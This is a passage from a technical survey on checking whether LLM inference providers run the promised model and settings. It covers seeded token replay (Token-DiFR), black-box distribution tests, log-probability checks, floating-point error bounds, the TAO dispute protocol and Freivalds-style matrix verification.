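Picking the token with the highest *zᵢ* selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The token with the highest *zᵢ* is the one with the smallest (−ln *uᵢ*)/*wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = exp(ℓᵢ/*T*). The quantity −ln *uᵢ* behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per minute on average, so dividing it by *wᵢ* gives the waiting time for an event that happens *wᵢ* times per minute on average. The probability that event *i* comes first is *wᵢ* / Σⱼ *wⱼ*, which is the softmax formula at temperature *T*.

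A provider and a verifier with the same seed and sampling code get the same random noise, so only the rounding errors in their logits differ. Those errors can change the selected token only where the highest totals are very close or where a token is on the edge of the top-*k* or top-*p* set. Karvonen and colleagues found that when the two parties' tokens differ, there are typically only two or three alternatives.

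Some software, including HuggingFace's, uses a single random number per token. It lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains the number. A verifier can replay this too, but needs a different score, based on how close the number lies to the claimed token's segment.

### The Token-DiFR score

Token-DiFR measures how far the provider's token was from winning in the verifier's replay. If *t̂* is the token with the highest total in the replay and *t*\* is the token in the provider's text, the score is

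δ = *z*(*t̂*) − *z*(*t*\*).

The score is zero when the tokens agree. Otherwise, it is how far off the logits would have to be, relative to each other, to explain the provider's choice. Because the method scales the noise instead of the logits, a score of 0.1 means the same error at every temperature.

Suppose three tokens are left after filtering and the temperature is 1. Rounding makes the provider's logit for "rain" one bf16 step (0.0625) lower than the verifier's.

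| Token | Verifier's logit | Noise | Verifier's total | Provider's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rain | 12.0 | 0.30 | 12.30 | 12.2375 |
| snow | 11.5 | 0.76 | 12.26 | 12.26 |
| hail | 9.0 | 0.10 | 9.10 | 9.10 |

The honest provider picks "snow" and the verifier would have picked "rain". The score is only 12.30 − 12.26 = 0.04, which rounding easily explains.

If the provider's text had "hail" instead, the score would be 12.30 − 9.10 = 3.20, or about 50 rounding steps. "Hail" has a probability of 3%, so an honest provider would sometimes pick it, and without the seed the verifier would have little reason to object. The seed shows that an honest provider would not have picked it this time.

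A single high score is still not proof. When Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same type of GPU as the verifier's, 99.9% of honest tokens scored 0.12 or less, but one in 10,000 scored above 1.93 and one in 100,000 above 4.28. Top-*p* filtering is a likely cause. A small error can push a token out of the provider's permitted set, and if that token had the highest total, the provider takes the runner-up, which may be far behind. An error can also leave the provider's token out of the verifier's set, which makes the score infinite. This affected about 0.04% of honest tokens.

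To keep a few such tokens from dominating the result, the verifier clips each score to a maximum Δ and averages over a batch of *n* tokens:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ min(δ, Δ).

It rejects the batch if *S* exceeds the threshold. In some cases, a good choice of Δ reduced the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. For detecting quantization, Karvonen and colleagues recommend clipping at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores. For rare bugs, they recommend the 99.999th percentile, because the evidence then lies in a few very large scores.

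### How many tokens the check needs

The table shows the percentage of the provider's tokens that exactly matched the verifier's, on the test bed that Karvonen and colleagues also used for their fingerprints. The honest runs in the first row all used vLLM.

| Configuration | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 99 | 99 | 97–100 |
| fp8 KV cache | 97 | 97 | 96 |
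| 4-bit weights | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Wrong seed | 76 | 79 | 85 |

In most honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched the replay exactly, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B the rate was only 97% on an A100 and 95% with HuggingFace software. Even with the wrong seed, at least three quarters of the tokens matched, because at most positions one candidate is so probable that the sampling noise rarely changes which token is chosen.

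Other measurements give similar mismatch rates. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing only the batch size flipped between 0.32 and 0.59% of tokens in two Llama models, counting each text only up to its first difference. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest answers from four models with a shared seed and found mismatches in 0.40 to 1.75% of tokens. The answers had at most 512 tokens, and between 41 and 87% of them contained at least one mismatch. Mismatches were concentrated at near-ties. When the two highest totals were less than about 0.04 apart, 10 to 40% of tokens mismatched, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the totals were more than about 2.2 apart. The size of the gap is therefore much more informative than the number of mismatches.

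The next table gives the detection results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model. The results are reported as strict AUC, which covers only false alarm rates below 1% and is 0.5 for guessing.

| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | fp8 KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
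| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The abstract's claim that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 again refers to the ordinary AUC. For the two smaller models, Karvonen and colleagues report that detecting 4-bit weights or a wrong seed takes 100 to 500 tokens, while detecting an fp8 cache typically takes 1,000 to 5,000, or up to about ten 500-token answers.

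Small changes take so many tokens to detect because a matching token scores zero no matter how the provider computed it. Suppose that 1% of an honest provider's tokens mismatch, compared with 3% for a provider using an fp8 cache, and that mismatches are independent. In 100 tokens, the expected counts are one and three, but the honest provider will have three or more mismatches about 8% of the time. In 1,000 tokens, the expected counts are 10 and 30, and rejecting at 20 or more would give a false alarm rate of about 0.3% and a miss rate of about 2%. Fingerprints need so few tokens because hidden states differ slightly even where the tokens match.

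The check detected the temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B only when provider and verifier had the same hardware and software, in which case a few thousand tokens were enough. Raising the temperature by 0.1 changes each total by only a tenth of its noise, so 99.9% of the resulting scores were 0.21 or less. By comparison, one token in a hundred scored above 0.61 when an honest provider used an A100.

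How the verifier combines the scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and chose at random between the two most probable candidates. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score didn't reveal the bug. When they set all but the largest 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging, 10,000 tokens were enough to separate buggy from correct inference perfectly.

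Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead accumulate evidence over whole answers. Suppose that at most 5% of honest answers contain a mismatch where the gap was wide. The verifier starts with an evidence value of 1, multiplies it by 5.75 after each answer with such a mismatch, and multiplies it by 0.75 after each answer without one. For an honest provider, the average multiplier is at most 0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The actual method adjusts the multipliers as it goes and averages over seven definitions of a wide gap. It raised no false alarms in resampled honest data from all four models. The guarantee assumes that the prompts, hardware and software match those in the data behind the 5% figure.

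### Checks that need no seed

Many providers don't share their seeds. The simplest check that works without them is cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* for a token that had probability *p* in the replay. Averaged over many tokens, it measures how improbable the text is under the promised model. Text from an altered model is usually slightly more improbable. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Karvonen and colleagues measured an average of about 0.51 for honest text, 0.53 with an fp8 cache and 0.56 with 4-bit weights. For changes such as quantization, cross-entropy needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens as Token-DiFR. It did better on the small temperature change that Token-DiFR missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, since a higher temperature directly increases the share of improbable tokens.

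A provider can defeat this check by lowering the temperature, which makes the text less surprising and offsets the effect of quantization. Karvonen and colleagues ran the 4-bit version of Llama at a temperature of 0.89 instead of 1.0, and the cross-entropy detector did little better than chance. The average cross-entropy fell to 0.46, slightly below the honest value, and the detector only flagged values that were too high. A two-sided test might have caught this, but a temperature of around 0.94 would probably have matched the honest average. Token-DiFR still detected the change. Its average score rose from 0.04 to 0.05 because the lower temperature added a second difference from the agreed sampling.

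Cross-entropy also depends on the subject matter. A list of consecutive numbers has much lower cross-entropy than a list of random ones, even when the promised model wrote both. Comparing the provider's answers with reference answers to the same prompts avoids this problem. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers per prompt from the provider and ten from their own copy of the model, for 20 to 25 prompts. They counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. If answers from the same source agree more often than answers from different sources, the sources probably have different output distributions. The test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models.

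In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one answer per prompt from the provider and 100 from the reference model. They score each answer by how highly the reference model ranked its tokens, then find the percentile of the provider's answer among the 100. If the models are the same, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. The test's power, averaged over every possible share of substituted answers, was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit models and 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit models. Each test used 100 provider answers of up to 30 tokens, or up to 3,000 tokens in total. With a shared seed, Karvonen and colleagues could detect 8-bit models from a similar amount of text, using one replay instead of 10,000 reference answers.

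These tests can also flag a model over harmless details. When Zhu and colleagues applied the earlier test to a Mistral model hosted by HuggingFace, it flagged the model every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

Sampling settings cause a larger problem because providers often choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that when the thresholds allowed for such settings, both earlier tests had zero power against a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. Its own method scores each answer by how much more surprising it is than expected under the promised model, finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, and counts the answers that still stand out. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below 6.9%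 on 26 honest endpoints and detects 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, an older version of the same model was never detected. The method also cannot detect mild quantization, because it counts several number formats as legitimate.

Customers who have no copy of the weights can still compare a reseller with the official service. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked both to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, and compared how often each answer came up. With 250 requests, costing less than five cents, they usually detected a complete swap among 16 models. But a reseller could recognize such odd questions and send only those to the real model. The choice of question also matters. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports that a question with many plausible answers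 revealed a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model, while a question with few did not.

### Reported log-probabilities

Providers can also report some of the probabilities they used to choose each token. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a scheme from Inference.net, a company that runs models on GPUs owned by third parties. For every token, the provider returns the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely candidates. These take 25 to 31 bytes per token after compression, compared with about 8 for TOPLOC and none for Token-DiFR. Most inference software can already report log-probabilities, so the provider doesn't have to modify it.

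The verifier picks ten random positions in the answer, recomputes the log-probabilities there, and keeps the candidate tokens that appear on both its own list and the provider's. It pools the provider's log-probabilities for these tokens into one set and its own into another. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value. The verifier accepts the work if the p-value is at least 0.95. In Singh's tests with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, honest providers using two types of GPU got p-values above 0.999. The p-value was about 0.15 for an fp8 version of the model and about 0.006 for a model with 1 billion parameters.

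The threshold can be this high because the two samples are far from independent. Each of an honest provider's numbers is almost identical to the verifier's number for the same token, so the p-value stays near 1. If the samples were independent and there were no real difference between them, the p-value would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this rule would reject 95% of honest providers. The p-value measures similarity here, but it doesn't give the false alarm rate that it normally would. The test also ignores which token each number belongs to, so comparing the numbers in pairs would probably be more sensitive.

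TOPLOC's published method fingerprints generated tokens as well as the prompt, contrary to Singh's argument that it checks only the prompt and therefore misses a provider that switches to a cheaper model for the answer. Both schemes do share a weakness that Karvonen and colleagues describe for fingerprints. A provider could generate the answer some other way, then run the promised model over it once to get the right numbers.

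Log-probabilities can also help monitor a service over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that requests one output token and averages the log-probability of each candidate token across runs, since the values vary from run to run.

### Greedy spot checks

At temperature 0, sampling adds no noise, so anyone with a copy of the model can use Token-DiFR without the provider's cooperation. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public providers of Llama-3.1-8B and replayed about 500,000 tokens per provider. For comparison, they ran the model themselves in bf16 and with fp8 weights, an fp8 cache, or 4-bit weights.

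Groq's score fell between those of the bf16 and fp8-cache runs, which fits the near-bf16 service it advertised. SiliconFlow's score was close to that of the fp8 run, also as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, the standard text that the software puts around a user's message, with an older system prompt. The verifier was therefore replaying a slightly different prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A spot check like this can confirm that a provider follows a specification closely, but a high score only shows that something differs, not that the provider used a worse model.

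Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could run the full model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for everything else. The provider can easily recognize greedy requests by the temperature the customer sets. Gao and colleagues note that, even with an honest provider, greedy decoding tests only the most probable token at each position, while most users sample from the whole distribution, so a fault in the sampling code would go unnoticed.

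Seeds solve both problems, but the provider has to accept or disclose a seed for each request and use sampling code that the verifier can reproduce. vLLM already supports per-request seeds. With seeds, a verifier can check any logged request afterwards, as Karvonen and colleagues emphasize in a later version of their abstract. The provider then can't limit its good behavior to requests that look like tests.

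### Speculative decoding

Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This often makes generation two to three times faster.

The verifier has little extra to do when speculative decoding is greedy, since the large model should still choose its most probable token each time. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) reports that 94% of 2,700 speculative answers, each 100 tokens long, were identical to the ordinary greedy answer. The rest diverged at 47 distinct points, where the top two logits were at most 0.023 apart, compared with a median gap of 3.0 over all positions. Token-DiFR would give almost all of these tokens a negligible score.

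Random sampling is harder to check. The standard method accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *q* is the draft model's probability for that token and *p* is the large model's. If it rejects the token, it samples a replacement from a distribution proportional to max(*p* − *q*, 0), calculated for every token. If it accepts the whole proposal, it samples one extra token from the large model. The resulting text follows the large model's distribution exactly, but each token comes from one of three procedures. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record which procedure produced each token. The verifier then replays the text through both models and computes how likely each token was, given the seed and the recorded procedure. Where no formula is available, the verifier can add small random errors to the logits, rerun the sampling step about 1,000 times, and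 count how often the claimed token is sampled. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested this, and other versions of speculative decoding would need their own rules.

The verifier also has to reproduce the random numbers for each step, even though the number of accepted tokens varies. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) describes software that computes them from the request's seed and the token's position in the text, so different GPUs can generate the same numbers without communicating, and a verifier could regenerate them later. *ReAnchor* (2026) uses a simpler acceptance rule, which keeps a proposed token only if it equals the token that the large model samples at that position. If the large model's samples came from Gumbel-max with a known seed, the verifier could ignore the draft model and check the text with ordinary Token-DiFR.

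## Error bounds for single operations and the settling of disputes

Fingerprints and token scores both depend on thresholds set using measurements of honest runs. A provider that fails a check can claim that its hardware rounds differently, and the verifier can rebut this only with past measurements. A mathematical bound on rounding error would be a stronger argument, because no honest computation could exceed it. Useful bounds exist for single operators, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax, but not for a whole network.

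### Why a bound on the whole network is too loose

*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) bounds the rounding error of a transformer by carrying the error from each part into the next. Each part magnifies the error it receives and adds some of its own. A guaranteed bound has to assume the largest possible magnification at every part, so the factors multiply and the bound grows exponentially with depth, as *LAMP* (2026) points out. If each of 32 layers could double an incoming error, an error of one millionth could grow to about 4,300. Logits are usually in the tens, so a verifier using this bound would have to accept any output.

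*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) ran the same models on different GPUs and compared the output of every operator. The average difference was typically between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth. It spiked in a few places but did not grow steadily from the first operator to the last.

The TAO system avoids the problem by checking one operator at a time. If the provider and the verifier agree on an operator's inputs, no earlier error enters the calculation, so the bound only has to cover the rounding inside that operator.

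### The worst case for a sum

The standard model of floating-point arithmetic says that a computed addition equals (*a* + *b*)(1 + δ), where |δ| is at most *u*, the unit roundoff. For FP32, *u* is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Adding three numbers in order gives

((*x*₁ + *x*₂)(1 + δ₂) + *x*₃)(1 + δ₃) = *x*₁(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) + *x*₂(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) + *x*₃(1 + δ₃).

Each term picks up one factor for every addition it goes through. In a sum of *n* terms that is at most *n* − 1 factors, whatever order the GPU chooses. A product of *m* such factors differs from 1 by at most γₘ = *mu*/(1 − *mu*), provided that *mu* < 1. The computed sum *ŝ* therefore satisfies

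|*ŝ* − *s*| ≤ γₙ₋₁ Σ|*xᵢ*|.

For 4,096 terms in FP32, γ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The bound is proportional to the sum of the terms' absolute values, which can be much larger than the sum itself. If the terms have magnitudes of about 1 and random signs, their absolute values add up to about 4,096, and the bound allows an error of about 1. The actual sum is typically around 64, so the allowed error is about 1.6% of the result.

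The formula fails for sums of 257 or more terms if the running sum is kept in bf16, where *u* is 1/256. For 4,096 terms, (*n* − 1)*u* is about 16, so the formula gives 16/(1 − 16), a negative number, which can't be a limit on the size of an error. This failure reflects a real loss of accuracy. If a program adds 4,096 ones in bf16, the total stops at 256, about 94% below the correct answer, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256.

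GPUs usually keep the running sum in FP32, so the FP32 bound applies to the sum. The final rounding to bf16 adds an error of up to 1/256 of the result.

### The probabilistic bound

The worst case requires nearly every rounding error to have the maximum size and to push in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, most of them cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of additions. Yao and colleagues use a bound of this kind, in which γₘ becomes

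γ̃ₘ = exp(λ√*m* *u* + *mu*²/(1 − *u*)) − 1 ≈ λ√*m* *u*.

The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²(1 − *u*)²/2). They set λ to 4, which gives 99.93%. For 4,096 terms in FP32, the bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, 16 times smaller than the worst-case bound. In bf16, it would allow an error of about 1.9 times that sum.

Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, prove bounds that also grow with the square root of *n*, but they acknowledge an old objection that rounding errors don't behave like random variables. In the sum of the 4,096 ones, for example, every addition after the total reaches 256 has the same rounding error, a loss of exactly 1.

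The 99.93% also applies to one sum at a time. A matrix product with a million entries could exceed the bound in about 670 of them and still be consistent with that figure, but TAO rejects an operator's output if even one entry exceeds the bound. This probably matters little in practice, because errors from honest computation are usually far below the bound.

### Bounding a softmax

For operators with several steps, Yao and colleagues follow the error from step to step. If a step computes *f* from inputs that already have errors, its output error is at most the sum of each input error times |∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*|, plus *u*|*f*| for the new rounding. A softmax over 4,096 scores between −20 and 20 shows how this works:

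1. The software subtracts the largest score *m* from every score, giving *zᵢ* = *xᵢ* − *m*. They allow an error of *u*(|*xᵢ*| + |*m*|), which is at most 40*u* here.
2. It computes *eᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*). The slope of the exponential function equals its value, so an absolute error of 40*u* in *zᵢ* becomes a relative error of 40*u* in *eᵢ*. The GPU's exponential function adds up to 2*u*, for a total of 42*u*.
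3. It adds up the exponentials to get *S*. The sum inherits a relative error of up to 42*u*, and the additions contribute γ̃, about 256*u*. The total is 298*u*.
4. It divides *eᵢ* by *S*. The relative errors of the two numbers add up, and the division contributes one more *u*, giving 42*u* + 298*u* + *u* = 341*u*.

In FP32, 341*u* is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, so a probability of 10% could be off by 0.0002 percentage points. Three quarters of the allowance comes from the long sum in step 3. Using the worst-case formula for that sum would raise the total to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

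TAO has similar rules for 35 other common operators. Its software computes the bounds in 64-bit arithmetic alongside the model's results. Operators that only move data, such as those that join two tensors (arrays of numbers), add no error.

Each bound limits the distance between a computed result and the exact one. Two honest results on opposite sides of the exact value can differ by up to twice the bound, but TAO allows the provider's result to differ from a reference computation by only one bound. An honest provider is therefore not guaranteed to pass, although the bounds are loose enough that it is unlikely to fail.

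### Measured error profiles

Even the probabilistic bound is much larger than real errors. The rounding error of an addition is proportional to the running total at that point, and the running total stays small when positive and negative terms cancel. The bound uses the sum of the absolute values instead, as if nothing cancelled.

Yao and colleagues therefore also measured the errors. They ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For every operator and every pair of GPUs, they computed the absolute and relative differences between corresponding output numbers and recorded 22 percentiles of each, from the 1st to the 100th. They took the largest value of each percentile over all inputs and pairs and multiplied it by three to get the threshold. A separate threshold for each output number would not work because the outputs can have different shapes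 for different inputs.

Checking many percentiles is stricter than limiting only the largest error. Suppose honest differences have a median of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and a maximum of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the thresholds are 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁵. A provider whose numbers are all off by 5 × 10⁻⁶ would stay well below the threshold for the maximum but exceed the threshold for the median.

The table compares typical measured errors with the theoretical bounds. BERT-large is an older transformer used here to classify text, and ResNet-152 is an image classifier with a different design.

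| Model | Measured errors | Theoretical bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | at most 10⁻⁶ for 80% of operators | about 10⁻³ for 69% of operators |
| Qwen3-8B | mostly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | mostly 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| ResNet-152 | around 10⁻⁵ | around 10⁻⁵, with some much larger |

For the two transformers, they estimate that measured errors are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. An independent test in *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) also found errors well below the bounds. It multiplied random matrices with 16,384 rows and columns in FP32 on an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD MI300X. The results differed from a 64-bit reference by at most about 0.005. For matrices like these, the worst-case formula allows an error of about 10 and the probabilistic one about 0.3.

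Veit argues that setting a tolerance by copying the measured error of one implementation is circular, since anything less accurate then fails automatically. Veit would instead base the tolerance on the number format, the operator's sensitivity and the accuracy that the application needs. This objection is strongest when the goal is to certify that a program is accurate enough. A verifier, however, needs to know whether honest hardware could have produced a given result, and measurements on a range of honest hardware are good evidence for that. They are weak evidence about hardware that nobody measured, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a new GPU or software library could exceed the measured thresholds and cause disputes between honest parties.

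TAO's thresholds raised no disputes over 1,000 honest inputs, even before being multiplied by three. This is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. The profiles also seemed stable as the number of inputs grew. For 90% of operators, the running median moved by no more than 5% over the last ten inputs. But the thresholds depend on the largest value over all inputs, which usually takes longer to settle than the median.

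### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

TAO is "optimistic" in the sense that a result counts as correct unless somebody challenges it within a set time. The procedure, which uses Merkle roots as commitments, has five steps:

1. The model's owner publishes Merkle roots for the weights, the thresholds and the graph, which lists the operators and how they connect.
2. The provider runs the model and publishes a hash that covers the roots for the weights and graph, the input, the output, and details of its hardware and software.
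3. A verifier reruns the model. If the outputs differ by more than the thresholds allow, it can open a dispute.
4. The provider cuts the list of operators into several consecutive slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The verifier recomputes the slices in order and picks the first one whose outputs exceed the thresholds. In doing so, it accepts all the earlier slices, and with them the inputs to the slice it picked.
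5. They repeat step 4 inside that slice until only one operator is left.

Suppose there are eight operators, each round splits the remaining ones into two slices, and the error is in operator 6. Operators 1 to 4 pass, so the error must be in 5 to 8. Next, operators 5 and 6 fail as a pair. Operator 5 then passes on its own, which leaves operator 6.

Similar procedures already existed for ordinary programs. They search for the first step where two runs differ at all. On GPUs, honest runs may differ at the first matrix multiplication, so an exact comparison would often stop there and identify the wrong operator as faulty. The thresholds let the search skip differences that rounding can explain.

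A coordinator records each move and enforces the deadlines. In the prototype, the coordinator is a set of programs on a test network of Ethereum, a public blockchain, but a trusted company could do the same job.

### Deciding the last operator

Once the dispute is narrowed to one operator, both sides agree on its inputs and disagree only on its output. If any number in the provider's output is outside the theoretical bound, the verifier demands a proof that the output differs from a reference computation by no more than that bound. The provider can't produce this proof and loses its deposit. The decision doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or on which GPUs were used for calibration. Yao and colleagues expect this check to catch cruder cheating, such as using a different model or undeclared quantization.

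If the output is inside the theoretical bound but outside the measured thresholds, a committee decides. Each member reruns the operator, compares the result with the thresholds and votes. The committee can enforce a much tighter limit than the theoretical bound, but only if more than half of its members are honest. TAO needs the committee because the theoretical bound is loose enough to allow deliberate manipulation, as TAO's developers confirmed by attacking Qwen3-8B.

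### What a dispute costs

The tested models had between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. With two slices per round, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds. In tests on BERT-large, using 12 or more slices reduced this to about three rounds. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 slices.

The table shows how much computation the verifier does during a dispute, as a multiple of one forward pass (a full run of the model), with two slices per round.

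| Model | Rounds | Forward passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 11 | 0.50–1.06 |
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 (image generator) | 12 | 0.39–1.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.46–1.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 11 | 0.51–1.05 |

The verifier's recomputation stays near one forward pass in total because the slices keep shrinking. In each round, the verifier recomputes only the first of the two slices, since the error must be in the second if the first passes. That takes about half a forward pass in the first round, a quarter in the next, and so on. The multiples vary because some operators need far more computation than others. They also exclude the full rerun that the verifier needs to detect a problem.

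Yao and colleagues report an overhead of 0.3% when there is no dispute. They measured it by running Qwen3-8B on 100 text samples with and without the software settings that make a GPU's results repeatable. A provider presumably needs these settings to reproduce its own intermediate results if someone challenges it later.

This figure probably understates the overhead of adopting TAO, because all the tests used FP32. Most providers run language models in bf16 or lower precision, and Yuan and colleagues estimated that FP32 doubles memory use and running time. TAO could in principle work with bf16 after a new calibration, but the thresholds would have to be much wider, since neighboring bf16 numbers are 65,536 times further apart than neighboring FP32 numbers.

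The language-model tests also covered only predicting a single next token. For longer answers, Yao and colleagues suggest finding the first disputed token and then searching inside the computation that produced it. They also propose a fixed rule for near-ties between tokens, such as always taking the one that comes first in the vocabulary, so that honest runs choose the same token. But honest runs on different GPUs can still fall on different sides of the threshold for a near-tie. If the threshold is a gap of 0.01, one run might compute a gap of 0.0099 and apply the rule while another computes 0.0101 and doesn't.

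### Checking matrix products with random vectors

Recomputing a single disputed operator takes little compute, but recomputing all of them takes as much as running the model. Matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work, can be checked faster with a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. To check a claim that *C* = *AB* for *n* × *n* matrices, the verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones, computes *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, and checks that they are equal. This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3*n*² multiplications, compared with *n*³ for the full product. With *n* = 4,096, the check needs about 1,400 times less arithmetic.

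In exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes, but a wrong one can pass by chance. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) gives an example in which the first row of *AB* − *C* is (1, −1) and the second is zero. Of the four possible vectors with entries 0 or 1, (0, 0) and (1, 1) miss the error because multiplying *AB* − *C* by either gives zero. The other two catch it, so the miss rate is one half.

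With one random vector *r* of 0s and 1s, the miss rate is at most 1/2. If some entry of *AB* − *C* is not zero, switching the matching entry of *r* between 0 and 1 changes (*AB* − *C*)*r*, so at most one of the two choices can give zero. With *k* independent vectors, the miss rate is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

The shortcut saves no work when the provider generates one token at a time for a single user. The product is then a matrix times a vector, and checking it takes as much work as computing it, as *Maverick* (2026) notes. A verifier can avoid this by choosing a secret vector *r* and computing *r*ᵀ*A* once for a fixed weight matrix *A*. Each later check of *Ab* needs only two dot products. The shortcut also saves the usual amount of work when a replay processes many tokens together.

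### Replacing equality with a tolerance

Rounding makes *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ slightly even when the provider is honest, so the verifier has to accept differences up to some tolerance ε. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, worked out what this does to the miss rate. They use a random vector whose entries follow the standard normal distribution. Each entry of (*AB* − *C*)*r* is then also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the length of the corresponding row of *AB* − *C*. If σ is the length of the longest row, the chance that every entry is within ε is at most

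2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this limit for several sizes of error.

| σ/ε | Miss rate with one vector | Miss rate with ten vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 95% | 63% |
| 1 | 68% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 26% | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 10 | 8% | about 1 in 100 billion |

Using more vectors greatly improves detection of errors above the tolerance but helps very little with errors far below it. Veit found the same pattern when changing one entry of a correct product and checking the result with 20 vectors. The check never detected changes of half the threshold or less, caught 60 to 82% of changes equal to the threshold, and caught all changes of at least 1.5 times the threshold. The results were similar on chips from Apple, AMD and NVIDIA.

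Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, set the tolerance at 6.06 × 10⁻⁴, three times the largest difference they saw in correct 16-bit products. A product computed in fp8 differed by 1.58 × 10⁻³ and failed, as did a correct product after they flipped one bit. Even a single matrix multiplication can therefore reveal lower precision. The random vector used in the check has to be unpredictable, like the projection in Activation-DiFR, because a provider that knew it in advance could hide an error half as large as the output. Alpay and Başaran therefore derive the vector from a hash of the claimed result, so that changing the result changes the vector.

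The check saves less time on real hardware than in theory. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, checking with ten vectors should take about 0.7% as long as the multiplication, but Veit measured 8.1% on an H100 in FP32. Multiplying by so few vectors leaves the GPU waiting for memory most of the time. At 1,024 rows and columns, the check took longer than the multiplication. At 32,768, it took 0.48% as long in FP32 and 2.69% as long in bf16, which speeds up the multiplication more than the check.

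### Verifiable attention

Freivalds' method doesn't apply to nonlinear steps such as the exponentials in a softmax. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng et al., 2026) adds a check for those steps. The verifier is a trusted execution environment, a part of the server's CPU that the rest of the machine can't tamper with, and it checks the work of an untrusted GPU in the same server. Earlier systems of this type computed every softmax in the trusted environment, which was slow for long texts, and rounded the numbers in matrix products to integers so that Freivalds' check could test for exact equality.

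In each attention head (one of several parallel attention computations), the model compares every token with the earlier ones to get a matrix of scores *S*. It then computes the exponentials *E* = exp(*S*), multiplies them by the value vectors to get *U* = *EV*, and divides each row of *U* by the sum of the matching row of *E*. The GPU does everything up to the division.

The CPU checks *U* with a secret, normally distributed vector *w* and accepts *U* if no entry of *E*(*Vw*) − *Uw* is larger than the tolerance. During decoding, the CPU stores *Vw* and appends one number to it for each new token.

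For the exponentials, the CPU uses the fact that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. It picks secret whole numbers *aᵢ* between 1 and *N* and computes, for each row of scores *sᵢ* and returned exponentials *yᵢ*,

*R* = log(Π *yᵢ*^*aᵢ*) − Σ *aᵢsᵢ*.

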